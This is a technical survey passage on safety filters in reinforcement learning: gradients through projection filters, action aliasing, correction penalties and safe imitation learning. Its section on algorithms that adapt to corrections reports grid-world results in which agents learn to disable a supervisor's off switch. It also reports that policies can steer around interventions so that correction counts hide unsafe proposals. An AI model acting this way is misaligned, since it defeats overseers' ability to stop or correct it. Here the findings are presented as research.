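| Variant | Gradient to the proposal | To the gain | To the position estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivative | $(0,\ 1)$ | 0.6 | $-3$ |
| Stop-gradient on the constraint | $(0,\ 1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Straight-through | $(3,\ 1)$ | 0 | 0 |

Under the straight-through variant, the policy learns to propose ever higher speeds towards the wall, although the robot never moves any faster. In the oblique example, the policy receives the gradient $(3, 1)$ instead of the correct $(1.44,\ -1.08)$, so it raises $u_2$ when it should lower it. For a projection onto a convex set, the inner product of these two gradients is never negative, and here it is 3.24. A small step of the action along the straight-through gradient therefore does not lower the predicted return in that state. This guarantee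 does not carry over to an update of the network's parameters, because they are shared across many states. Gros and colleagues show that leaving out the Jacobian generally biases the gradient of a deterministic policy, and they recommend including it.

A straight-through filter also differs from a filter in the environment, although neither computes the Jacobian. With a straight-through filter, the critic evaluates executed actions and has no information about the correction, unlike a critic that learns from proposed actions.

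For log-probability updates such as PPO's, the choice between these variants disappears. Gros and colleagues prove that the correct update for the filtered policy is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[a(x, \tilde u)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(u \mid x)\right]$$

with the advantage of the executed action and the log-probability of the proposed one. The filter piles up probability on the boundary, because many proposals end at the same point, so the executed action has no ordinary probability density to differentiate. Their proof replaces the filter with a smooth, invertible approximation. The density of the executed action is then the density of the proposal times a factor that describes how the filter stretches space. For a given proposal this factor does not depend on $\theta$, so it drops out of the gradient, and the result still holds as the approximation approaches the real filter. This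 is why PPO has to store the proposal: the log-probability of the corrected action would give a different and generally wrong update.

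## What the policy can learn with and without the filter's gradient

The filter's derivative matters when the algorithm differentiates a critic. It does not change the best return a policy can reach, and for some algorithms it does not change any update. With or without the derivative, training does not generally teach the policy to propose safe actions itself.

### The same best return

Markgraf and colleagues prove that, if the set of safe actions is convex, the two setups that train with the filter share the same optimal value function. The setups differ only in whether the filter counts as part of the world or part of the agent. The robot moves the same way in both, so a policy with the same parameters earns the same return. Each setup can also represent any safe policy the other can, because the policy can propose safe actions itself and the filter leaves them unchanged.

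This result compares two ways to train under one filter. Whether the filter itself costs return is a separate matter, and the theorem of Oh and colleagues addresses it. Their argument rests on the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value of a state through the best achievable value of the next state $x'$. In the filtered environment it reads

$$v^*(x) = \sup_{u}\ \Big\{ r(x,\Phi(x,u)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[v^*(x') \mid x, \Phi(x,u)\big] \Big\}$$

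where the supremum runs over all proposals, safe or not. The problem of finding the best policy that never violates safety has the same equation, except that the supremum runs over safe actions only and there is no filter. The outputs of a perfect filter are exactly the safe actions, so both searches cover the same executed actions. With bounded rewards and $\gamma < 1$ the equation has only one solution, and the two problems therefore have the same best value. A policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the filtered environment also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy, provided it runs through the same filter.

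The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts inside the largest region that some policy can stay in forever, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time. If an algorithm has a convergence proof for ordinary problems of this kind, the proof also applies in the filtered environment as long as its other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold there. This covers tabular Q-learning, for example, but typical deep reinforcement learning has no such proof.

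The strongest assumption is that the filter is perfect. The CBF filter at the wall is not, because with a gain of 1 it also slows a robot that would have stopped in time. For such a filter, the Bellman argument guarantees only the best return among policies that obey the filter's limit. A cautious gain may therefore reduce the return in a way that no training method can recover.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots with safety constraints. A two-wheeled car had to reach a goal between four pillars or drive fast along a circle inside a square wall. They trained it with SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that differentiates a critic and adds a bonus for random behaviour. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether the current situation was safe. The other simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback controller,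 and accepted it if the car could come to a safe stop. They compared these with SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected amount of constraint violation.

Over five runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations, and the neural filter allowed fewer than either comparison method. On the goal task, both filtered policies matched unfiltered SAC, and CPO caught up only after much longer training. On the circle task, the policy with the simulating filter learned faster than all the others and ended with a clearly higher return. The authors attribute this to the filter removing many wasted attempts, since high speed along the circle often leads to the wall.

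These results agree with the theorem but do not strictly test it, because neither filter was perfect and nobody knows the best possible return on these tasks. The advantage on the circle task was in how well SAC learned within a fixed number of steps, which the theorem does not cover.

The theorem covers only the policy run through the filter. If the return at the wall rises with speed, a policy that proposes full speed in every state is optimal once the filter reduces its actions to the limit. This policy is consistent with the theorem, but it would crash without the filter.

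### Updates that are the same in both setups

A2C (advantage actor-critic) is a simple relative of PPO that weights log-probabilities by an estimated advantage. It usually computes that estimate by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which needs only a critic $v(x)$ that evaluates states:

$$\hat a_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\beta)^l\, e_{t+l}, \qquad e_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(x_{t+1}) - v(x_t)$$

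$e_t$ measures how much better a step turned out than the critic predicted, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead the estimate extends. These formulas contain no actions, and the recorded states and rewards are the same whether the filter counts as part of the policy or of the environment, so the advantages are the same too. Gros and colleagues showed that the correct update in both setups multiplies the advantages by the gradient of the proposal's log-probability. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that runs of the two setups with the same starting parameters and settings remain identical at every update. For A2C with GAE, it therefore makes no practical difference whether gradients flow through the filter.

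The proof does not cover PPO, which also limits how far the probability of a recorded action may change in one round of updates. If both setups compute this limit from the stored proposals, it does not depend on whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or the environment, so the same reasoning should apply. It would not apply if one setup used the probability of the executed action, because many proposals lead to the same executed action, and their combined probability changes differently from the probability of any one of them.

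This equivalence does not hold for every stochastic policy. SAC samples its actions, but it differentiates a critic $q(x,u)$ with respect to the sampled action, so the filter's derivative can enter its update as it does for a deterministic policy.

The filter's many-to-one mapping still affects A2C. Suppose the return at the wall rises by 3 for each unit of speed up to the limit of 0.2, and the policy draws its speed from a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2. A higher mean improves the return only for proposals below the limit, which make up about 2.3% of the total. The expected return therefore rises by about $3 \times 0.023 \approx 0.07$ per unit of the mean. This gradient is weak, but it points towards the wall, because a higher mean makes noise less likely to slow the robot below the permitted speed. Exploration noise can thus lead A2C to reinforce unsafe proposals.

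### Action aliasing with a differentiated critic

For deterministic policies the two setups use different critics. With the filter in the policy, the critic $q_{\text{pol}}$ evaluates executed actions. With the filter in the environment, the critic $q_{\text{env}}$ evaluates proposals. For a given policy and exact critics, the definitions imply

$$q_{\text{env}}(x,u) = q_{\text{pol}}(x, \Phi(x,u))$$

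since a proposal is worth exactly as much as the action that replaces it.

At the wall, $q_{\text{env}}$ is constant in the proposed speed $u_1$ when $u_1$ exceeds 0.2. Its gradient at the proposal $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ is $(0,\ 1)$. Applying the filter's Jacobian to the gradient at the executed action, $(3,\ 1)$, gives the same vector. With exact critics, the two setups therefore agree even for deterministic policies, except at boundary points where the derivative does not exist. They differ in practice because one computes the filter's effect exactly, while the other must learn it from data.

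Action aliasing causes the missing component in both cases. Markgraf and colleagues describe the effect as a "flat-lining critic" when the filter is in the environment, and it is known in the literature as the zero-gradient problem when the filter is in the policy.

The zero-gradient problem occurs at every intervention, however good the critic is, because the Jacobian removes the perpendicular component exactly. A real network only approximates the flat critic. It tends to round off the sharp edge where the return stops changing, so some slope remains on the unsafe side. Markgraf and colleagues suggest that such errors may help learning.

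Whether the critic's remaining slope moves the proposal back towards the safe range depends on the task. If the best speed at the wall is 0.1, the return decreases as speed rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and is flat beyond that. A critic that smooths the corner at 0.2 still slopes downwards slightly past it, which pulls a proposal of 0.25 back. If the return instead rises all the way to 0.2, the same smoothing pushes the proposal further out. Far from the boundary, the critic may have little relevant data, and its slope can point in any direction.

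The exact Jacobian gives the right direction along the boundary from the first update. At the oblique constraint in the previous section, it turned the gradient $(3,\ 1)$ into $(1.44,\ -1.08)$, reversing the sign of the second component. A critic of proposals has to learn this reversal from experience, in every region of states where the constraint has a different angle. Neither setup has the better gradient in general, because the filter in the policy gives an exact gradient that is always zero in the directions the filter removes, while the filter in the environment gives an estimated gradient that may not be quite zero in those directions.

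### When aliasing costs return

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the effect in a single state of a quadrotor balancing task. They trained a critic on random actions, then moved one action, a pair of thrusts, along the critic's gradient for 50 steps. Without a filter, the action reached the best safe action. With the filter in the environment, it stayed outside the safe set, and even the corrected action was not the best one. With the filter in the policy, it made no progress in the perpendicular direction and also missed the best action.

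The paper repeats this experiment in a navigation task where an obstacle stands between the robot and its goal. The best action overall is unsafe, and the best safe action lies on the boundary of the safe set. With the filter in the environment, the action again settled outside the safe set, but directly opposite the best safe action, so the filter would correct it to exactly that action. With the filter in the policy, the action got stuck at a corner of the safe set.

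The difference comes from where the best safe action lies. If it lies on the boundary of the safe set, the filter can project an unsafe proposal onto it, and aliasing in the perpendicular direction does no harm. If it lies in the interior, the policy has to propose a safe action to reach it, because projecting an unsafe proposal always puts the executed action on the boundary. To get back into the safe set, the policy has to move its proposal in the perpendicular direction, where it has no gradient.

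Corners can lower the return even when the best action lies on the boundary. Suppose the ceiling from the previous section also limits the upward velocity to 0.3, and the critic's gradient at the executed action $(0.2,\ 0.3)$ is $(3,\ -1)$. Rising more slowly along the wall would be safe and would improve the return. But the gradient through the filter at the proposal $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ is $(0,\ 0)$, because both constraints are active and small changes to the proposal leave the executed action at the corner.

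Each of these demonstrations changes one free action in one state. In a real policy, all states share the same parameters, so an update in a state where the filter doesn't intervene can also move the proposed actions in other states out of the flat region. Aliasing then slows learning rather than stopping it. In Markgraf and colleagues' benchmark experiments, aliasing hurt deterministic policies more when the filter was part of the policy.

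### Why neither setup requires safe proposals

For any policy $\pi$, the policy $\Phi(x, \pi(x))$ proposes the action the filter would have executed. With the filter on, both policies produce the same motion and return, but $\Phi(x, \pi(x))$ never triggers an intervention. For example, one robot approaching the wall might always propose the current speed limit, while another always proposes 1.0. They behave identically in training, but without the filter only the robot that proposes 1.0 hits the wall.

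A training objective that consists only of the return cannot favour one of these policies over the other, with or without the filter's gradient, so neither setup requires internalisation. This holds only if the reward depends on the executed action. If a designer computes an energy penalty from the policy's raw output, an extreme proposal is penalised more than the action that replaces it would be, which unintentionally penalises corrections.

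*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* directly tests policies trained without gradients through the filter. Three simulated robots had to cross an arena with four obstacles, using only what they could sense nearby, while a CBF filter prevented collisions during training. With the filter removed, robots trained with SAC collided in 98.3% of episodes, although they all reached their goals.

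The paper's alternative was implicit Q-learning (IQL), a method that evaluates only actions in the recorded data. It learned from the executed actions and fitted the policy to them, giving more weight to those that turned out well. Without the filter, robots trained with IQL collided in 8.0% of episodes and reached their goals 99.9% of the time.

The SAC result shows that a high return with the filter on may reveal little about the policy itself. The result is also worse than the theory requires, since aliasing keeps unsafe proposals from lowering the return but doesn't make them raise it. SAC's bonus for randomness may have contributed. Where many proposals have the same result, spreading them out increases the bonus without reducing the return, so SAC's objective favors using the unsafe region.

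The comparison with IQL does not isolate the effect of aliasing, because IQL differs from SAC in more than the action it learns from. Its policy imitates safe actions directly, and the training gave extra weight to steps where the filter had intervened. Learning from executed actions was also not enough in unfamiliar situations. When the experimenters put 16 robots into an arena with two obstacles, both policies collided in every episode. The filter had kept near-collisions out of the training data, so the policies had few examples of how to avoid them in a crowd.

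A policy can still become safe without any special incentive if the task rewards it. If the best safe action is unique and lies in the interior of the safe set, an optimal policy must propose it, because projecting an unsafe proposal never produces an interior action. Balancing tasks are often like this because the upright position is both safe and the goal. In navigation around an obstacle, the fastest safe route usually runs along the boundary, and the policy can propose unsafe actions throughout without lowering its return. Some tasks switch between these cases. In the building-control task that Markgraf and colleagues use, the agent weighs indoor temperature against electricity costs, and whether safety and performance align depends on which matters more at the time.

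Even full agreement between the task reward and safety makes safe proposals optimal but not necessarily easy to learn. With the filter in the environment and no penalty, a deterministic policy in their experiments averaged 0.01 interventions on a pendulum and 194 on the quadrotor, although both tasks reward staying near a safe equilibrium. A policy that starts with gentle actions inside the safe set may never enter the flat region, while one that starts outside the safe set has to find its way back in.

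### Which action the critic should learn from

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists four records a learning algorithm can keep after an intervention: the proposed action with the reward that followed, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both the penalised proposal and the executed action. It treats the executed action as the correct record, for the same reason as Bista. But the record an algorithm needs also depends on its policy update, which has to use the critic in a way that matches how the critic was trained.

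| Critic learns from | Update evaluates the critic at | Filter's Jacobian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions | The proposal | Left out | Correct; the critic contains the filter's effect |
| Executed actions | The executed action | Included | Correct |
| Executed actions | The executed action | Left out | Generally biased |
| Executed actions | The proposal | Left out | Unreliable; the critic has no data on unsafe actions |

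Gros and colleagues derive the update in the second row. For a deterministic policy with a projection filter it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi(x)\ \nabla_u \Phi(x,u)\ \nabla_{\tilde u}\, q(x,\tilde u)\right]$$

where the critic describes the filtered policy and the average runs over the states that policy visits. Their warning that leaving out the Jacobian biases the gradient applies to this critic. It does not count against training with the filter in the environment, where the critic of proposals already contains the factor. Someone who reads the warning as a general argument for gradients through the filter overlooks the first row of the table.

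The last row describes a mistake that is easy to make with algorithms that learn from stored data. The designer stores executed actions but leaves the policy update unchanged. The update then uses the critic's value for $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ at the wall, but the critic has been trained only on examples with a speed of at most 0.2. If the return increased with speed up to that limit, the critic will probably extrapolate the trend and overvalue the unsafe proposal. The robot never executes that action, so no later experience corrects the error.

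The critic's own training needs the same care. It usually learns from a target that combines the reward with the predicted value of the next state and action. A critic of executed actions needs the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, q\big(x',\ \Phi(x', \pi(x'))\big)$$

with the next proposal filtered as well. Otherwise the unreliable values of unsafe actions enter the estimates for safe ones. Every critic update then has to run the filter on a batch of stored states, in addition to the filtering during the robot's motion. IQL avoids this by using a value that depends only on the next state.

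Continuous action masks are an exception. They rescale every action to fit the safe action set, even those already safe. According to the survey, learning from the executed action then causes inconsistencies because the recorded action never matches the policy's output. For policies that weight log-probabilities, the rule is still to score the proposed action. Gros and colleagues extend this rule to filters that plan several steps ahead, as long as the planner's cost function does not depend on the policy's parameters.

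### Projecting the choice of a Q-learning policy

Q-learning has no separate policy network. It learns $q(x,u)$ for the best possible behaviour and chooses the action with the highest value. Gros and colleagues show that projecting that action onto the safe set can reduce return, even if the critic is exact for all safe actions, because the closest safe action need not be the best one.

Suppose the predicted return at the wall is

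$$q(u) = -\left(d_1^2 + d_1 d_2 + d_2^2\right), \qquad d = u - (1.0,\ 0.5)$$

The best action overall is $(1.0,\ 0.5)$, with a value of 0. The filter changes it to $(0.2,\ 0.5)$, whose value is $-0.64$, although $(0.2,\ 0.9)$ is also safe and has a higher value of $-0.48$. A robot that isn't allowed to drive fast towards the wall should compensate by moving faster sideways, but the projection doesn't account for this because it measures only the distance between actions.

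Gros and colleagues recommend choosing actions by maximising $q$ directly over the safe set. The training target must then also use the best safe next action. In the example, this method finds $(0.2,\ 0.9)$. It also avoids relying on the critic outside the safe set, where an apparent maximum may be an artefact of missing data.

Another remedy would be to train a critic to estimate the value of proposals in the filtered environment. This critic gives $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ the value $-0.64$ and $(1.0,\ 0.9)$ the value $-0.48$, so the highest-valued proposal leads to the right action after filtering, though the proposal itself may be unsafe. Neither remedy is available when the filter is added only at deployment, so the projection can turn a good choice into a poor one.

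### Algorithms that ignore, avoid or adapt to corrections

Which action is recorded also affects whether an algorithm accounts for future interventions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse this for any mechanism that changes an agent's actions, from safety constraints to damaged motors. They assume the algorithm observes the executed action and prove their convergence results for values stored in a table.

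Besides Q-learning, they study two versions of Sarsa, which estimates the value of the current policy from the reward and the value of a next action. "Virtual" Sarsa draws this next action from the policy, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the action the system executed. Their fourth method, evolution strategies, tries variations of the whole policy and keeps those with a high total reward.

| Algorithm | Next action in the value estimate | Response to modified actions |
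|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest value | Ignores the modification |
| Virtual Sarsa | Drawn from the policy | Ignores the modification |
| Empirical Sarsa | The executed one | Avoids states where modification will cost reward, but ignores it for the current action |
| Evolution strategies | None | Adapts both its actions and the states it visits |

Two small grid worlds show that none of these responses is always desirable. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not press the button, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes most later actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa took the whisky, while the other two avoided it.

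A safety filter's intervention rate may fall even if the policy hasn't learned to propose safer actions. A policy that takes later corrections into account can steer towards states where the filter restricts it less. For example, a robot might detour through open space because the filter slows it near walls, but still propose full speed if it came close to one. An evaluation that only counts corrections would not detect that the robot still proposes unsafe speeds near walls.

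Langlois and Everitt point out that the result for Q-learning changes if the algorithm records the proposed action. The modification then becomes part of the environment's response, and Q-learning takes it into account. This works for a projection filter, whose output depends only on the state and the proposed action, but not for a supervisor that inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to intervene.

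One case that matters for A2C and PPO is left open. REINFORCE, the basic method that weights log-probabilities by the return, behaved unlike the other algorithms. In a test with three actions, where a mechanism favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely, REINFORCE earned an average reward of $-0.54$, compared with $-0.46$ for Q-learning and $0.55$ for evolution strategies. The estimator of Gros and colleagues does not resolve this case, because the mechanism reacts to the policy's probabilities and there is no single proposal to score.

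Q-learning from executed actions ignores the filter. If the reward penalises crashes, it should in principle find the best behaviour for a robot that will later run without the filter, including avoiding the wall, provided the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly, as the convergence proof requires. A working safety filter never lets the agent execute unsafe actions, so their values in the table never change from the ones the designer chose. If an unsafe action's initial value is high, the policy keeps proposing it forever. If the value is low, the policy appears to have learned caution, but it avoids the action only because of that initial value.

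## Penalties and losses that teach the policy to propose safe actions

With the filter on, the proposal $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ at the wall earns exactly as much as $(0.2,\ 0.5)$, so the return alone cannot teach the policy to prefer the safe one. The usual remedy is a correction penalty, a training cost that grows with the size of the correction:

$$h(x,u) = w\,\lVert u - \tilde u\rVert^2$$

The designer chooses the weight $w$. At the wall the correction is 0.8, so the penalty is $0.64w$ and rises at a rate of $2w \times 0.8 = 1.6w$ per unit of proposed speed. The penalty changes the gradient that reaches the policy from $(0,\ 1)$ to $(-1.6w,\ 1)$, which moves the proposal back towards the limit.

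The penalty has to grow with the size of the correction. A fixed penalty for every intervention would give unsafe proposals a lower return than safe ones, but it would penalize a proposed speed of 0.3 as much as a speed of 1.0. The return would still be flat beyond the limit, so differentiating the critic would still give the policy no gradient there.

### A penalty in the reward

When the filter is part of the environment, the designer can subtract the penalty from the reward at every step. The critic of proposals then learns

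$$q_{\text{aug}}(x,u) = q_{\text{env}}(x,u) - q_{\text{pen}}(x,u), \qquad q_{\text{pen}}(x,u) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k h_{t+k}\Big]$$

where $q_{\text{pen}}$ is the discounted sum of the current and all later penalties. The learning algorithm itself stays the same. The method also works for PPO and A2C, because proposals that need smaller corrections now get higher advantages.

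Because the penalty passes through the critic, it also covers future corrections. A safe action loses value if it takes the robot to a state where the policy will propose an unsafe action.

The same reward penalty does not help when the filter is part of the policy. The critic then receives only the executed action. The data may contain $(0.2,\ 0.5)$ once with a penalty of $0.64w$ and once with none, and the critic can only learn an average. Even if it could distinguish the two cases, its gradient would still pass through the filter's Jacobian, which removes the component perpendicular to the wall. The penalty therefore has to reach the policy by a path that bypasses the filter.

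### A distance loss on the policy

The simplest such path adds the penalty directly to the policy's loss. Markgraf and colleagues call this a per-sample loss, because it scores each proposal separately. The update becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\pi(x)\,\nabla_u\Phi(x,u)\,\nabla_{\tilde u}\,q_{\text{pol}}(x,\tilde u)\ -\ w\,\nabla_\theta\lVert \pi(x)-\Phi(x,\pi(x))\rVert^2\right]$$

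The second term does not need the filter's derivative. For a convex safe set, the gradient of the squared distance with respect to the proposal is $2(u-\tilde u)$, twice the correction. At the wall, this gradient is $(1.6,\ 0)$. The filter has already computed $\tilde u$, so the extra term adds almost no computation, and it also works with filters that can't be differentiated.

This loss moves an unsafe proposal toward the boundary of the safe set but no further. The pull is proportional to the remaining correction. With $w = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, each step on the action removes a fifth of the correction, which falls from 0.8 to 0.64, then to 0.51, and after ten steps to 0.09. While the proposal remains outside the safe set, the Jacobian still blocks the part of the critic's gradient perpendicular to the boundary, even if the best action lies well inside. The number of interventions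 can therefore stay high while the corrections become tiny.

For a policy that samples actions from a normal distribution, Markgraf and colleagues apply the loss to the distribution's mean. Actions sampled around a safe mean may still be unsafe, and this loss does not penalize them.

### A separate critic for corrections

Markgraf and colleagues propose a second remedy for a filter in the policy. A separate network, the penalty critic, learns $q_{\text{pen}}$ from the proposed actions, with the training target

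$$y = w\,\lVert u-\tilde u\rVert^2 + \gamma\, q_{\text{pen}}(x',u')$$

where $u'$ is the next proposal before filtering. The policy update subtracts this critic's gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\pi(x)\,\nabla_u\Phi(x,u)\,\nabla_{\tilde u}\,q_{\text{pol}}(x,\tilde u)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\pi(x)\,\nabla_u q_{\text{pen}}(x,u)\right]$$

The task gradient still passes through the filter, while the penalty gradient acts directly on the proposed action. In a demonstration that moved one free action for 50 steps, the per-sample loss brought the action to the boundary and the penalty critic brought it into the interior.

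The wall example shows where the extra push comes from. Suppose each step lasts half a time unit and the policy will propose a speed of 0.2 at the next step regardless of its current speed. If the robot moves at 0.2 now, it ends up 0.1 from the wall, where the speed limit is 0.1, so the filter will correct the next proposal by 0.1. If it moves at 0.1 now, it ends up 0.15 from the wall and the next correction is 0.05. Both speeds are safe now, but the slower one leads to a smaller penalty later, so $q_{\text{pen}}$ has a nonzero slope inside the safe set, where the distance loss is zero.

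An exact penalty critic would have this slope only on the safe side, because all proposals outside the safe set lead to the same executed action and thus the same future corrections. But a neural network smooths the kink at the boundary, so some of the slope extends outside and pushes the proposal into the safe set. There, the filter's Jacobian is the identity, so the task critic's full gradient can take the policy to the best action.

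| Remedy | Setup | Gradient at the proposal $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ | Effect on a safe proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | Filter in the environment | $(-1.6w,\ 1)$ | Discourages actions that lead to later corrections |
| Per-sample loss | Filter in the policy | $(-1.6w,\ 1)$ | None |
| Penalty critic | Filter in the policy | $(-1.6w,\ 1)$ | Discourages actions that lead to later corrections |

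For A2C with a state-value critic, the reward penalty and the penalty critic produce the same updates, just as the two setups do without a penalty.

### Earlier remedies

Designers encountered the missing gradient soon after they began putting projections into policies. *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) attached a quadratic program to a policy network so that a robot arm executed only the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. It updated the policy twice on each batch of experience. The first update assigned the proposed action the reward minus a penalty for violating the constraints. The second assigned the reward to the executed action, as if the policy had proposed it.

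Gros and colleagues later proved that the algorithm should score the proposed action, so the second update is not the correct policy gradient. But it makes safe actions more likely whenever they turn out well. An industrial robot arm trained with this method learned to reach targets around obstacles, in simulation and on the real machine, while executing only actions that satisfied the constraints.

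Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021) introduced PROF in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*. PROF combines a differentiable projection with the per-sample distance loss. They recommended adding this loss after examining the gradients that the projection passes back. When used with PPO, PROF projects the mean of the action distribution, samples around the projected mean, and projects the sample again. The log-probability depends on the projected mean, so its gradient passes through the first projection.

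In a building-heating task, PROF used 4% less energy than the best earlier learned controller while largely keeping the temperature in the required range. In a simulated power grid, PROF controlled solar inverters and kept the voltage within its limits at every one of more than half a million one-second steps, starting from an untrained network. A standard control rule exceeded the upper limit 22% of the time. The projection kept PROF within the limits from the first step, so the gradients and the extra loss could only affect how well the policy used the safe actions, which here meant how little solar power it wasted.

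*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) avoids sending the task gradient through the projection at all. It uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which optimises over a convex set by moving part of the way towards the best point of the set in the gradient's direction. For each state it computes a better safe action and then trains the network to reproduce it:

$$c = \arg\max_{w' \in \text{safe set}} \ \nabla q(x,\tilde u)^\top w', \qquad u_{\text{target}} = \tilde u + \beta\,(c-\tilde u)$$

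Suppose the motors at the wall allow a speed of at most 1 in each direction. With the critic's gradient $(3,\ 1)$ at $(0.2,\ 0.5)$, the best safe point in that direction is $c = (0.2,\ 1)$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the target is $(0.2,\ 0.55)$. Regression then moves the proposal from $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ towards this target, which both reduces the correction and improves the sideways speed. If the critic's gradient pointed away from the wall, the target would lie inside the safe set. Frank-Wolfe updates can therefore reach interior actions without a penalty critic, because they use the critic's gradient before the Jacobian removes any part of it.

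### Separate steps for imitation and safety

In imitation learning, the network copies an expert's actions, so there is no return for the filter to flatten. The loss compares the network's raw output with the demonstration, and it keeps pulling that output further outside the safe set even when the output is already unsafe. A penalty then has to counteract this pull.

Suppose the expert at the wall demonstrates a speed of 1.0, and training minimises

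$$\tfrac12 (u_1-1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\max(0,\ u_1-0.2)^2$$

The minimum is at $u_1 = 0.2 + 0.8/(1+\lambda)$. The network proposes 0.6 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.28 with $\lambda = 9$, and no finite $\lambda$ brings it down to 0.2. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* proves that, in general, the remaining distance from the safe set equals the size of the imitation gradient divided by $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ also forces smaller learning steps, which slows the imitation.

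The paper therefore alternates between the two losses instead of adding them. Each round takes one imitation step and then a block of safety steps, which train the network's outputs towards their own projections. Suppose that at the wall the output starts at the limit of 0.2, the imitation step moves it a tenth of the way to the demonstration, and each safety step halves the remaining correction. The imitation step moves the output to 0.28, and five safety steps bring it back to 0.2025. More safety steps would bring it closer to the limit without weakening the imitation step. In the theory, the number of safety steps per round grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so that the violation on the training states tends to zero.

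The algorithm can keep the projections fixed during a block or recompute them before every safety step. Fixed projections work as targets only if the network can reproduce them exactly in all training states at once. If the projections are recomputed, each safety step only has to move the outputs roughly towards the safe set.

In the main experiment, a policy learned to drive a simulated race car and used no filter after training. During training, the policy drove part of the time, while an expert supplied the correct action for each state the car reached. The expert averaged 5.171 seconds a lap but left the track or spun in 31 of 120 episodes.

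| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Added penalty, best weight ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Interleaved, one safety step | 11.7% | 5.142 s |
| Interleaved, fixed targets | 6.1% | 5.142 s |
| Interleaved, recomputed targets | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The interleaved runs in the table used a weight of 10, which in this method only scales the safety steps. At weights of 10 and 100, 1.2% of episodes had a violation, compared with 12.7% at weights of 1 or less, and lap times hardly changed. With the added penalty, raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 made the car slower and less safe, with violations in 20.7% of episodes. Part of the interleaved method's advantage comes from extra computation, but training with an added penalty and the same number of filter calls still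 resulted in violations in 5.7% of episodes.

The theory does not explain this success. The filter changed the action in only 6 to 7.5% of the states used for the safety steps, and 88 to 95% of the squared change that these steps made to the network's outputs fell on states that needed no correction. The benefit came mostly from the data. A new network trained by plain imitation had violations in 3.6% of episodes when it learned from states collected during an interleaved run, compared with 30.6% when it learned from states collected during a plain imitation run. The safety steps had changed where the car drove while the dataset was growing, and the expert's advice in those states was safer to copy. These results give little reason to expect the same gain from a fixed set of demonstrations when corrections are rare.

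### Penalising danger instead of distance

The size of a correction is only a rough measure of how dangerous the proposal was. The same steering correction shifts a car ten times as fast sideways at 30 metres per second as at 3. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, replace distance with an "imaginary cost", the difference between how unsafe the next state would have been after the proposal and how unsafe it is after the correction:

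$$\Delta\phi = \phi\big(f(x,u)\big) - \phi\big(f(x,\tilde u)\big)$$

Here $f$ predicts the next state and $\phi$ is a safety index that is positive when the state is unsafe. A simulator has to evaluate the action the robot did not take, but only during training. On a task with a point robot and four hazards, this cost led to fewer violations than a cost based on the size of the correction.

Sun and colleagues also avoid choosing a weight. Their algorithm maximises the return subject to the constraint that the expected largest imaginary cost in an episode is at most zero. In a single deterministic run from a safe state, the imaginary cost is zero with the filter on exactly when there would be no violation with the filter off, and both runs then follow the same path. This equivalence requires a filter that acts only when the next state would be unsafe. A cautious CBF filter also corrects some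 policies that would have been safe, although a policy that never triggers it still follows the same path without it. If the constraint holds only on average, individual runs can still differ with and without the filter.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the violated constraint directly. They learn a model that describes the robot's motion with linear equations in a larger set of variables, and derive a CBF-QP from it. The policy's loss in SAC then includes

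$$\lambda_h \sum_j \max\big(0,\ a_j^\top u - b_j\big)^2$$

with $\lambda_h = 1$. With one constraint, the penalty equals the squared correction times $\lVert a\rVert^2$, so it depends on how strongly the action affects the barrier. At the wall $\lVert a\rVert = 1$ and nothing changes. For their simulated quadrotor $\lVert a \rVert$ was about 0.002, which shrinks the penalty by a factor of about 200,000. With a weight of 1, the penalty can have contributed almost nothing there, and the low violation rate must come from the filter or the task reward.

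In this method, no gradient passes through the filter. The critic learns from executed actions, but the policy update evaluates it at the proposed action, where its values are unreliable. If the critic's slope of 3 at the wall continued into the unsafe region, a penalty with weight 1 would oppose it with a slope of only 1.6 at a speed of 1.0, and the policy would keep proposing higher speeds.

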